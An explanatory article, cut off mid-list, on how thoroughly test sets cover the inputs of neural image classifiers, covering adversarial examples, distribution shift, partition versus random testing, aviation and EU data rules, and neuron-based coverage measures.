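# Input Coverage and Errors in Image Classifiers: Testing, Adversarial Examples and Distribution Shift

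## Image classifiers, their errors and the idea of covering inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Doctors use classifiers to read scans, carmakers to recognise obstacles and ecologists to sort photographs of wild animals. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled images rather than being given them by a programmer. Before relying on a classifier, people test it on images that were not used in its training, but these are always a tiny share of the images it could be given. Work on input coverage tries to measure how much of the range of possible images a test set represents, and to increase that share.

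### What a classifier computes

CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network that classifies these images takes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 as input and outputs ten class scores (Maji 2026, university lecture). The network then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability that it assigns to class c given the image x is usually written p(c | x), and the label is the class with the highest probability.

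The network has layers of neurons between its input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to it and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The collection has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

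A classifier's error is a valid image that it labels wrongly. An image is valid if it belongs to the classifier's task and people can recognise its correct label. Grey static has no correct label, so no label for it counts as an error. The error rate is the probability that the classifier mislabels an image drawn from the setting where people use it. Nobody can compute this probability exactly, so testers estimate it from a sample. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network mislabels about 520 of 10,000 test images, which gives an estimated error rate of 5.2% if the images in use resemble those in the test set.

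Many of those 520 mistakes may have the same cause, and a tester learns little more from fifty near-identical failures than from one. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore group misclassified images by their features and by the kind of mistake, and treat each cluster as one fault. The clusters are only an estimate, because a network's mistakes can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

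### Where natural images lie

The input space is the set of all possible images of a given size. If each of the 3,072 numbers takes one of 256 values, as in an ordinary image file, the space holds 256 to the power 3,072 images, or roughly 1 followed by 7,398 zeros. Nearly all of them look like random noise. The input distribution is the set of probabilities with which images arise where the classifier is in use. A wildlife camera and a car camera with the same resolution share an input space but have very different input distributions.

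An image classifier returns a label for every possible input, including random noise. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. The resulting images can still look like noise to a person. They vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas photographs of any one class vary in only 10 to 20, depending on how the directions are counted.

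That small second number fits the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. The surface's dimension is the number of independent ways an image can change while staying on it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial but repeat two arguments for it from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. First, every photograph has close neighbours that are also photographs, such as copies with slightly different contrast or brightness. Second, randomly chosen pixels almost never form a meaningful picture, so the probability distribution of natural images must be concentrated in a very small part of the space.

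Pope and colleagues also measured the dimension. On a d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by about 2 to the power d, so d can be estimated from the distances to an image's nearest neighbours. If T_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at one image is the inverse of the average of log(T_k / T_j) over the neighbours nearer than the kth. A suitable average over all images gave 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, depending on k, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image. As a check, they applied the method to artificial images from a generator with only ten free settings, and the estimates settled near ten.

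No single estimate of intrinsic dimension is very reliable, though. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports results from eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in camera position and lighting, so the correct dimension should be three. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For handwritten 1s, where the expected value is 8 to 11, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

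The idea of a single surface is probably also too simple. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, point out that a handwritten 2 can be gradually bent into any other 2 while remaining a 2, but the intermediate shapes between a 2 and an 8 are usually neither. They trained a separate image generator for each class. On most of the collections they tried, these generators produced better images than a single generator using the same total amount of computing, which they read as a sign that the classes lie on separate surfaces. The estimated dimension also differed between classes in all but one collection.

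The number of images needed for coverage depends heavily on the dimension of the space. Pope and colleagues note that sampling just the corners of a cube takes 2 to the power d measurements, where d is the dimension. At 13 dimensions that is 8,192, which a test set of 10,000 images could supply. At 26 dimensions it is 67 million, and at 3,072 it is a number with 925 digits. Covering the whole input space is therefore hopeless, and mostly pointless, since most of the images in it look like static. Covering only the natural images is conceivable, but how feasible it is depends on their dimension, which nobody knows well.

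### Adversarial examples and distribution shift

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes the classifier err. For example, a network might correctly label a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog. The usual rule lets an attacker change each of the image's 3,072 numbers by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an image file. A person still sees the same dog, but the network may now label it "cat".

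Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change the rule allows. Testers can't try every change, so they run a set of strong attack programs and count the images on which every attack fails. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these did not. Salvatore and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0% for the network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy, which means that for every photograph the network labelled correctly, there was an altered copy within the limit that it mislabelled.

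Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training images and that of the images the classifier receives in use, and it can occur without an attacker. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives an example in which a recognition system returned "cow" and "pasture" for a cow on grass, each with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, it returned "mammal", "water" and "beach", but not "cow".

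The shift can occur at a single location. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes classifiers for camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. At six of the traps, extra training on each trap's earlier images lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The paper traces these losses to severe shifts between training and test images, such as training images taken mostly by day and test images mostly by night.

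### Code coverage and its two assumptions

The idea of measuring what tests have covered comes from ordinary software testing. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes several measures. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of jumps between statements that the tests take, and path coverage is the share of whole routes from start to finish that they follow. According to the textbook chapter *Structural Testing*, measuring coverage helps testers judge whether they have tested enough, and a statement that no test has run suggests what to test next.

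An example program in Zhu and colleagues' survey computes an invoice. Product X costs £5 and product Y costs £10. Totals above £200 get a 5% discount, totals above £1,000 get 20%, and orders of more than thirty X get a further 10%. The program has two cases for the quantity of X and three for the total, which makes six paths, so six orders that each follow a different path give full path coverage. The paths divide all possible orders into six cells, and the tester assumes that if the program handles one order in a cell correctly, it handles the rest correctly too.

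Even here the assumption can fail. If the programmer gave the extra discount for thirty or more X instead of more than thirty, an order of exactly thirty X would come out wrong, but six tests elsewhere in the cells would all pass. Testers know about this kind of mistake and add tests at the boundaries, which they can do because the boundaries are written in the program.

A neural network has no such written boundaries. It performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and only the numbers differ. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed that code coverage is therefore a poor measure of how well a network has been tested. Ten randomly chosen ImageNet images ran 100% of the lines of code in each of three networks, but pushed only 0.3% to 1.5% of the neurons above a chosen activation level. The paper proposed counting neurons instead of lines, which was the first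 of a family of measures called neuron coverage.

Changing the unit being counted does not make the reasoning behind the count sound. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that two assumptions made by testers of ordinary software do not hold for networks: that inputs in the same cell either all fail or all pass, and that high coverage requires varied inputs.

Adversarial examples are a problem for the first assumption. The dog and its altered copy are almost the same image, yet the classifier labels only the original correctly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found adversarial examples spread throughout the cells that such measures define, while natural images were very sparse there. A correctly labelled photograph is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is right about the rest of the cell. If cells were small enough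 to separate every image from its altered copies, there would be far too many for any test suite (the set of images used in a test) to fill.

Some evidence supports the second assumption. In a small digit-reading network with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. A suite with all ten digits should therefore reach more neurons than a suite with only 8s. The link between coverage and diversity is weaker when the differences between images are finer than this. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between neuron coverage and the diversity of natural test images, meaning how much the images' features differ from one another.

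The number of images may explain part of this. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) compared an ordinary test set with less diverse sets of images. On most of the older measures, a less diverse set of equal size scored about the same as the test set, and one ten times as large scored highest. A measure that counts the cells reached tends to rise with the number of images, because another image can add a cell but never remove one. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a later critique, treats that property as a core principle of coverage and faults the earlier paper's replacement measure for lacking it. Comparisons of coverage should therefore use suites with the same number of images.

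### Inside the network or on the inputs

Coverage is the share of a defined set of cells that a test suite reaches. Some measures define the cells by what happens inside the network, such as the activation values of its neurons. Others define them by the images themselves, for example by combinations of visible features. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and found that about 87% of the proposed measures need some access to the network's internals, while the rest use only its inputs or outputs.

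A tester who buys a classifier from another company may not have access to the neurons needed to define internal cells. Internal cells are also specific to one network, so the same test suite can score differently after retraining, while cells defined on images alone can stay fixed. However, defining cells on images requires someone to decide which image features matter, whereas internal measures use the features the network learned in training.

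*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage shows only that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned, which may be the wrong ones. If the training photographs had no cows on beaches, a test suite that also lacked them could still score well on neuron coverage. Measures of input coverage have the same problem when their features come from the same training photographs.

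### Finding errors and reducing them

Two questions matter when deciding whether coverage is worth the effort: does a test suite with wider coverage find more errors, and does a training set with wider coverage produce a classifier with fewer? According to Guo and colleagues, coverage-guided testing rests on the assumption that the answer to the first is yes. That assumption is about where errors lie in a network that testing leaves unchanged, while the second question is about how training changes the weights.

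A yes to the first question does not guarantee a yes to the second. Suppose a search finds a thousand errors, all in a kind of image that makes up one in every 100,000 in use. Even a perfect repair would lower the error rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, while the CIFAR-10 network above has an error rate of 5.2%. The repair may also fail to generalize, so that a classifier retrained on cows on beaches still misses cows in snow. Or it may cause new errors on images that the network used to label correctly.

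Evidence that broader training data reduces errors doesn't show that test suites with higher coverage scores find more errors. For example, adding night-time photographs to the training set might remove most of a wildlife classifier's errors at night, but a tester still wouldn't know whether the suite with the higher coverage score finds more of the errors that remain.

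## Deciding whether tests should estimate the error rate or find errors

People test a classifier either to estimate how often it will err in use or to find errors that engineers can study and fix. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) argue in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that these aims call for different tests. Estimating the error rate requires images that resemble everyday use, but errors are easier to find with odd images that seldom turn up in an ordinary sample, such as a deer half hidden by fog.

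The theory behind this choice comes from testing ordinary software. It also applies to classifiers because it assumes only that a program is right on some inputs and wrong on others.

### Random testing and partition testing

In random testing, the tester draws images independently from the input distribution. If the error rate is θ, the classifier labels n images all correctly with probability (1 − θ)^n. The probability of finding at least one error is therefore

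P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

In partition testing, the tester divides the possible images into k cells that don't overlap, such as day and night photographs, and draws a chosen number from each. Let p_i be the probability that an image in use falls in cell i, θ_i the error rate inside that cell, and n_i the number of tests there. The probability of finding at least one error is then

P(partition) = 1 − ∏(1 − θ_i)^(n_i),

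where ∏ means that the terms for all k cells are multiplied together. The overall error rate is the average of the cells' rates weighted by their probabilities, θ = Σ p_i θ_i. For a fair comparison the n_i add up to n.

Cells are rarely uniform (all right or all wrong), so testers have to decide how many images to take from each.

### An example with 100 tests

Suppose a wildlife classifier's images fall into ten cells. Nine common cells each hold 11% of the images, 99% in total, and the classifier errs on 0.1% of them. The tenth cell, animals in fog, holds the remaining 1%, and the classifier errs on 20% of those. The overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299, or about 0.3%, and about two thirds of all errors occur in fog.

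With 100 random tests, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99701^100, or about 0.26. On average, only one of the 100 images shows fog, and there is a 0.37 chance that none does. With ten tests in each cell, the chance of finding an error rises to 1 − 0.999^90 × 0.8^10, or about 0.90. Nearly all the gain comes from testing ten fog images instead of about one.

Now suppose the classifier never errs in fog but errs on 0.3% of images in the common cells. The overall error rate hardly changes, at 0.297%, and random tests still find an error with probability 0.26. Ten tests per cell do slightly worse, at 1 − 0.997^90, or about 0.24, because ten of the tests go to the fog cell, which has no errors.

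A third option is to test each cell in proportion to its probability, which here means eleven images from each common cell and one from fog.

| How the 100 tests are spread | Errors: 20% in fog, 0.1% elsewhere | Errors: none in fog, 0.3% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.259 | 0.257 |
| In proportion to probability | 0.275 | 0.257 |
| Ten per cell | 0.902 | 0.237 |

Roughly speaking, an even spread is more likely than random testing to find an error if the cells that receive extra tests have above-average error rates, and less likely if they have below-average ones. In this example, the possible gain is far larger than the possible loss, because the single rare cell takes only nine tests away from the others. But if one cell held 99% of the images and nine rare, error-free cells shared the other 1%, ten tests per cell would leave only ten in the large cell, where the errors are. With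 an error rate of 0.3% in that cell, the chance of finding an error would be about 0.03, against 0.26 for random testing.

### Why proportional allocation is never worse than random

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) identified conditions under which partition testing does better or worse than random testing. For example, it is no worse when all cells are the same size and get the same number of tests. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) generalized some of these results. That work led to the rule that, for cells of any size, partition testing is never worse than random testing if each cell's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs.

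The rule follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Here p_i is the probability that a random input falls in cell i, and θ_i is that cell's error rate. Random testing with n tests misses every error with probability (Σ p_i(1 − θ_i))^n. Partition testing with n_i = n p_i tests in each cell misses every error with probability (∏(1 − θ_i)^(p_i))^n. The sum is the arithmetic mean of the cells' success rates, weighted by p_i, and the product is their geometric mean with the same weights. The geometric mean is never larger, so proportional allocation is never more likely than random testing to miss every error. The two probabilities are equal only if every cell has the same error rate.

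*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) also reports a proof of the converse, that only proportional allocation is guaranteed to be at least as good as random testing wherever the errors lie. Exact proportions are often impossible. With fifty tests, for example, a cell with 1% of the images would get half a test. The paper's remedy is to give every cell one test and then give each further test to the cell with the fewest tests relative to its size. In simulations, about 99% of nearly proportional allocations had a better average chance of finding an error than random testing.

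Simeon Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional allocation makes partition testing imitate random testing, and his simulations showed little difference between them. Chen and colleagues reply that in most of those simulations both methods were already almost certain to find an error, so the results could not differ much. They add that random testing may never reach a very small cell. The fog example partly supports Ntafos, because proportional allocation raises the chance of finding an error only from 0.259 to 0.275. Proportional allocation protects against a bad choice of allocation but does little to expose errors in rare cells. Chen and colleagues call it conservative and recommend it for testers who know nothing about where the failures are.

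A tester without such knowledge may still not need a guarantee against the worst case. Suppose the tester treats the cells' error rates as independent random quantities with the same mean μ and runs one test in each of the k cells. The average probability of missing every error is then (1 − μ)^k, whatever the sizes of the cells. With k random tests, the corresponding probability is the average of (1 − θ)^k over the possible values of the overall error rate θ, which is at least (1 − μ)^k because the curve bends upwards. Under these assumptions, one test per cell can do worse than random testing on a particular classifier, but not on average. The case for testing rare cells more heavily is stronger if they tend to have higher error rates, as they well might when similar images are rare in the training set.

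### Which cells are worth having

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, started much of this debate by simulating random and partition testing. For partition testing, they used 25 or 50 cells with one test in each. About 2% of the cells had failure rates above 98%, and the rest had rates below 4.9%. Partition testing did only slightly better. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Hamlet and Taylor varied the model's settings and found random testing at least 80% as effective as partition testing every time.

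These results differ from the jump from 0.26 to 0.90 in the fog example because a cell's failure rate in Duran and Ntafos's model was unrelated to its size, so the extra tests in small cells went to cells with high and low failure rates alike. In one of Hamlet and Taylor's simulations that also had no link between size and failure rate, the chance of finding a failure was 0.68 for partition testing and 0.58 for random testing. When they made cells with high failure rates less likely to occur in use, the figures became 0.71 and 0.48. Making the cells less uniform had a smaller effect, and in a separate experiment it reduced partition testing's effectiveness by at most 22%.

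Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing gains its advantage only from extra tests where failures are likely, so a few cells with high error rates are more useful than many neatly defined cells with ordinary error rates. They propose "suspicion testing", which in ordinary software means running extra tests on, for example, routines that failed an inspection or that the least experienced programmer wrote. For a classifier, the extra tests might target conditions that are scarce in the training set or that an earlier version handled badly.

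*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. The fog example suggests that a general verdict is of limited use, because the result depends so much on the cells and how tests are allocated among them.

Testers can also spread their tests without defining any cells. In adaptive random testing, they draw several candidates at random, run the one farthest from all earlier tests, and repeat. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 12 faulty programs. In nine of them, this method needed far fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure, up to 50% fewer. In the other three, the failing inputs were scattered rather than clustered, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The method can help with images only if the distance measure puts images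 with similar errors close together.

### Estimating the error rate from an uneven suite

An evenly spread suite gives a misleading error rate if the tester only counts failures. In the original fog example, ten tests per cell produce 90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.09 errors on average. The tester would then report an error rate of about 2.1%, seven times the true rate of 0.3%. If the errors were all in the common cells instead, the measured rate would be 0.27% on average, slightly below the true 0.297%.

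The correction is to weight each cell by its probability. If x_i is the number of errors found in cell i, the estimate is

estimated θ = Σ p_i (x_i / n_i).

Suppose the ten fog images produce two errors and the other 90 images produce none. The raw error rate is 2%, but the weighted estimate is 0.01 × 2/10, or 0.2%. A single weighted estimate can be off, but the average over many repetitions approaches the true rate.

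Weighting can make an evenly spread suite more precise than random tests. In the original fog example, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the true value) of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for 100 random tests. With errors only in the common cells, the figures are 0.57 and 0.54. A suite designed to find errors can therefore also estimate the error rate. But in all four cases the standard deviation is larger than the error rate, so 100 tests are too few to measure a rate of 0.3%.

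The correction works only if the tester knows the cells' probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that these are often unknown for new software, can change over time and differ between users. If fog made up 3% of the images in autumn instead of 1%, the classifier's error rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% even if each cell's error rate stayed the same. The tester could update the estimate by changing the weights, without running new tests, if the autumn fog images resembled the earlier ones.

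Chen and colleagues prefer to draw inputs uniformly when looking for faults, which doesn't require knowing how people will use the program. Images drawn this way would almost all be noise, so testers of image classifiers need at least a rough idea of the input distribution.

The images within each cell must also be a fair sample of that cell. If the tester picked the ten hardest fog photographs, or altered them until the classifier failed, the classifier's error rate on them would be a poor estimate of its error rate on fog photographs in general, and changing the cell's weight could not correct it.

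Some errors also matter more than others. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and colleagues that, when tests find no failures, the best allocation is in proportion to each cell's probability multiplied by the loss a failure there would cause. A rare cell in which a car's classifier might overlook a pedestrian would then get many more tests than its probability alone suggests.

### What error-free tests and coverage figures support

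If n random tests find no errors, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is zero. The bound is about 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. It follows from the fact that if the error rate were θ, all n tests would pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

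The same bound holds for proportional allocation because it is at least as likely as random testing to expose an error. With ten tests in each of the ten cells above, the bound is slightly weaker, at 3.2%, because the common cells get fewer tests than their proportional share.

Showing that an error rate is very low takes many tests. By Hamlet and Taylor's calculation, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. One successful test in each of 100 cells gives high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25. Hamlet and Taylor also warn against rerunning old tests after a repair, since a test that exposed a fault has no special significance once the fault is gone. Calculating a new bound on the error rate requires new images, which people usually have to label.

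The evidence about a single cell is even weaker. If a classifier labels ten fog images correctly, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate on fog images is below 26%. A classifier that mislabels 20% of fog images would have an 11% chance of passing all ten tests.

A test suite that covers 95% of cells may not cover 95% of the images in use, because the missing 5% of cells could hold almost none of those images or most of them. Covering a cell also doesn't show that the classifier works there. If the classifier labels one image from a cell correctly, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate in that cell is below 95%.

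Coverage does give the tester a list of the cells with no tests. If the cells' probabilities are known, it also limits how much the untested cells could add to the overall error rate. Suppose a suite covers the nine common cells but has no fog images, so it covers 90% of the cells and 99% of the images in use. If the error rate in the covered cells is 0.1%, the overall rate must lie between 0.099%, if the classifier never errs in fog, and 1.099%, if it always does. The tester needs fog images to narrow that range.

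### What safety guidance asks of the data

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. The paper defines requirements in terms of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. EASA expects the test data to cover this whole domain with the necessary "completeness and representativeness".

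EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes according to operating parameters, such as altitude and time of day, and counting the data points in each box. Representativeness means that the data follow the right distribution and that each item was sampled independently. Applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare distributions of simple parameters. EASA warns that such parameters may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background.

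Completeness and representativeness can conflict in a small suite. In the fog example, a suite with ten images per cell would be complete but contain ten times too many fog images. A random sample of 100 images would be representative on average but would contain no fog images about 37% of the time. A tester can satisfy both properties by collecting enough images, using separate suites, or weighting a complete suite to estimate the error rate.

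EASA also asks applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of operating parameters. This is far easier than covering every combination, because ten parameters with five ranges each have about 9.8 million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs of ranges, and each image covers 45 of those pairs. However, a suite that covers every pair can still miss an error that requires three conditions at once, such as fog, dusk and a wet lens.

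The concept paper does not specify how much coverage is enough. Applicants must assess completeness case by case, usually with a good deal of expert judgement. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case study by EASA and Collins Aerospace that checked coverage by inspecting a plot of the data. The paper's own method removes combinations of conditions that are impossible or not critical to safety, then requires at least one test in every remaining combination. On a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, it reduced the space to be covered by about 60%. That system takes a few numbers as input rather than images, so defining the combinations was much easier than it would be for a camera. Stefani and colleagues also stress that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour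 but does not guarantee it.

EASA's rules were still unfinished in late 2026. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) lists a first set of proposed regulations from November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper from 3 June 2026. Comments on Issue 03 were due by 12 August, according to EASA's consultation notice (2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, published during the agency's September AI conference, reports that the comment period for the regulations had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A planned second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

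ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It says that developers should define and check the completeness and representativeness of their datasets. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full international standard.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't set a minimum coverage or number of images per cell, so providers have to justify their own choices.

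These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force moved the start date for high-risk systems in the Act's own list of uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by existing EU product law have until 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay is that companies should have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

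## Measuring coverage inside the network

Testers can define cells by the activations that an image produces inside the network, rather than by the conditions EASA suggests, such as time of day. They run each test image through the classifier, record the activations and count the cells reached. They can calculate this score without labelling the images.

A layer of three neurons is enough to show how the main measures differ. Suppose each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 5 on the training images, and three test images produce these activations:

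| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Image 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Image 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |

### Neuron coverage

In neuron coverage, each neuron is one cell. A test suite T covers neuron n if at least one of its images pushes the neuron's activation, φ(x, n), above a threshold t. With N as the set of all neurons,

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|,

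where the vertical bars mean "the number of". With t = 1, the three images cover A and B but not C, so coverage is 67%. With t = 0.5, image 1 covers all three neurons by itself, and no further image can raise the score.

Pei and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that a neuron with a low activation has little influence on later neurons. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* objects that neurons below the threshold can still affect the result. Counting neurons one at a time also misses combinations. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that has a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron and mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. A photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both neurons without revealing that error.

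Neuron coverage often stops rising early. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions experiments in which a few inputs reached 100% coverage. Coverage can also level off far below 100%. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) used a threshold of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 network with 2,208 neurons. The 10,000 ordinary test images covered 26.2% of the neurons, and adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this only to 27.0%.

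### Sections, boundaries and the most active neurons

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several finer measures. Most of them use the lowest and highest activation that each neuron had on the training images. In k-multisection coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections, and each section is a cell:

KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

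With k = 5, the three images reach three of A's sections, two of B's and one of C's, which is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Image 3's activation of 5.5 in neuron B doesn't count, because it is outside the training range.

An image reaches at most one of each neuron's k sections, so s images can cover at most s/k of the sections. The choice of k therefore largely determines how fast the score levels off. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, Ma and colleagues found that 10,000 test images covered 68.5% of the sections with k = 1,000 and 37.2% with k = 10,000.

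Boundary coverage counts only activations outside the training range. Each neuron has two cells, one above its highest training activation and one below its lowest. If test images push U neurons above their range and L neurons below it, then

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|).

Strong-activation coverage counts only the upper cells:

SNAC(T) = U / |N|.

In the example, only neuron B leaves its range, so boundary coverage is 1/6 and strong-activation coverage is 1/3. In many networks, neurons output zero instead of a negative number. If a neuron's activation was zero on some training image, no image can make it lower, so boundary coverage often can't reach 100%.

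Boundary scores rise slowly on ordinary photographs, which resemble the training images. A sample of 5,000 ImageNet test images reached 2.8% of the boundary cells in VGG-19 and 4.1% in ResNet-50, both large networks. The score also depends heavily on any margin the tester adds to the range. In the 268-neuron network, a margin of one standard deviation of each neuron's activation cut boundary coverage from 8.6% to 1.1%.

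Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test image. It doesn't use the training range. With k = 1, images 1 and 2 cover A and image 3 covers B, so coverage is 67%. With k = 2, every neuron is in the top two for some image, so coverage is 100%.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations of each layer's k most active neurons across all layers. With k = 2, the three images produce three patterns: A and B, A and C, and B and C. In a large network, nearly every image can produce a different pattern, so the count may be close to the number of images. In VGG-19, 5,000 ImageNet images produced 4,999 patterns, even with k = 1. In a digit-reading network with only 52 neurons, 10,000 images produced 76.

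### Surprise coverage

Kim and colleagues objected that counting neurons conveys little about any single image. They first give each image a surprise score, which measures how much its activations differ from those of the training images. The distance-based version is

DSA(x) = a / b.

The surprise score is a/b, where a is the distance from the image's activations to those of the nearest training image with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training image's activations to those of the nearest training image with a different predicted class. Suppose the classifier labels an image "cat". If the nearest training image it also labels "cat" is 0.5 away, and that training image is 2 away from the nearest one with a different predicted class, the surprise score is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

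The likelihood-based version uses the density of training activations around the image. The tester places a small bell curve at each training image's activations and averages the curves to get a density f(x). The surprise score is −log f(x), which is high where training images are rare. Because this takes a lot of computation, Kim and colleagues use one layer and leave out neurons whose activations hardly vary.

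To turn the scores into coverage, the tester chooses an upper bound and divides the range from zero to that bound into equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. Suppose the bound is 2, there are four buckets, and images 1, 2 and 3 score 0.25, 0.4 and 1.2. They fall into two of the four buckets, so coverage is 50%.

Each image can fill only one bucket, so a suite needs at least 1,000 images to cover 1,000 buckets. Surprise coverage therefore saturates more slowly than neuron coverage. In the CIFAR-10 experiment where neuron coverage rose from 26.2% to 27.0%, distance-based surprise coverage rose from 66.2% to 84.1%.

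The tester must choose the upper bound, the number of buckets and often the layer. Kim and colleagues set the bound for the likelihood-based version by hand, at 2,000 for a digit-reading network and 100 for the CIFAR-10 network. The choice of layer can reverse the ranking of images. For one type of adversarial digit, a detector using surprise scores from the first layer separated altered from ordinary images almost perfectly. With scores from the last hidden layer, it did worse than guessing because the altered digits scored lower than the ordinary ones.

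### Neuron path coverage

Neuron path coverage uses only the neurons that contributed most to the classifier's decision. Xie and colleagues work backwards from the output score for the predicted class, dividing it among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions. In each layer, they keep the neurons with the largest positive contributions until those contributions add up to more than a chosen share of the score. The neurons kept across the layers form the image's critical path.

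They then group the critical paths of the training images in each class and merge each group into a typical path. They compare a new image's path with each typical path for its predicted class. The similarity in a layer is the number of neurons the two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if one path contains neurons A and B and the other contains A and C, their similarity is 1/3. Each cell is a range of similarity values in one layer of one typical path. With ten classes, four typical paths per class and 200 ranges, there are 8,000 cells per layer, and one image can reach at most four of them. A second version uses distances between activations instead of path similarity.

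Xie and colleagues set neurons to zero to test whether the paths matter. In a CIFAR-10 network, zeroing the neurons on an image's critical path, on average 17.9% of each layer, changed the label in 100% of cases. Zeroing all the other neurons changed it in 0.1%. The difference was smaller in a network trained on ten ImageNet classes. With one setting, the critical paths contained 41.1% of the neurons, but zeroing the rest still changed 12.5% of the labels.

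### Neural Coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. NLC has no cells. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how strongly they vary together. The paper derives it from eight requirements for a coverage measure:

1. It should describe activations as continuous numbers, not as "on" or "off".
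2. It should take account of correlations between neurons, because neurons in a layer work together.
3. It should describe how the activations in a layer are distributed.
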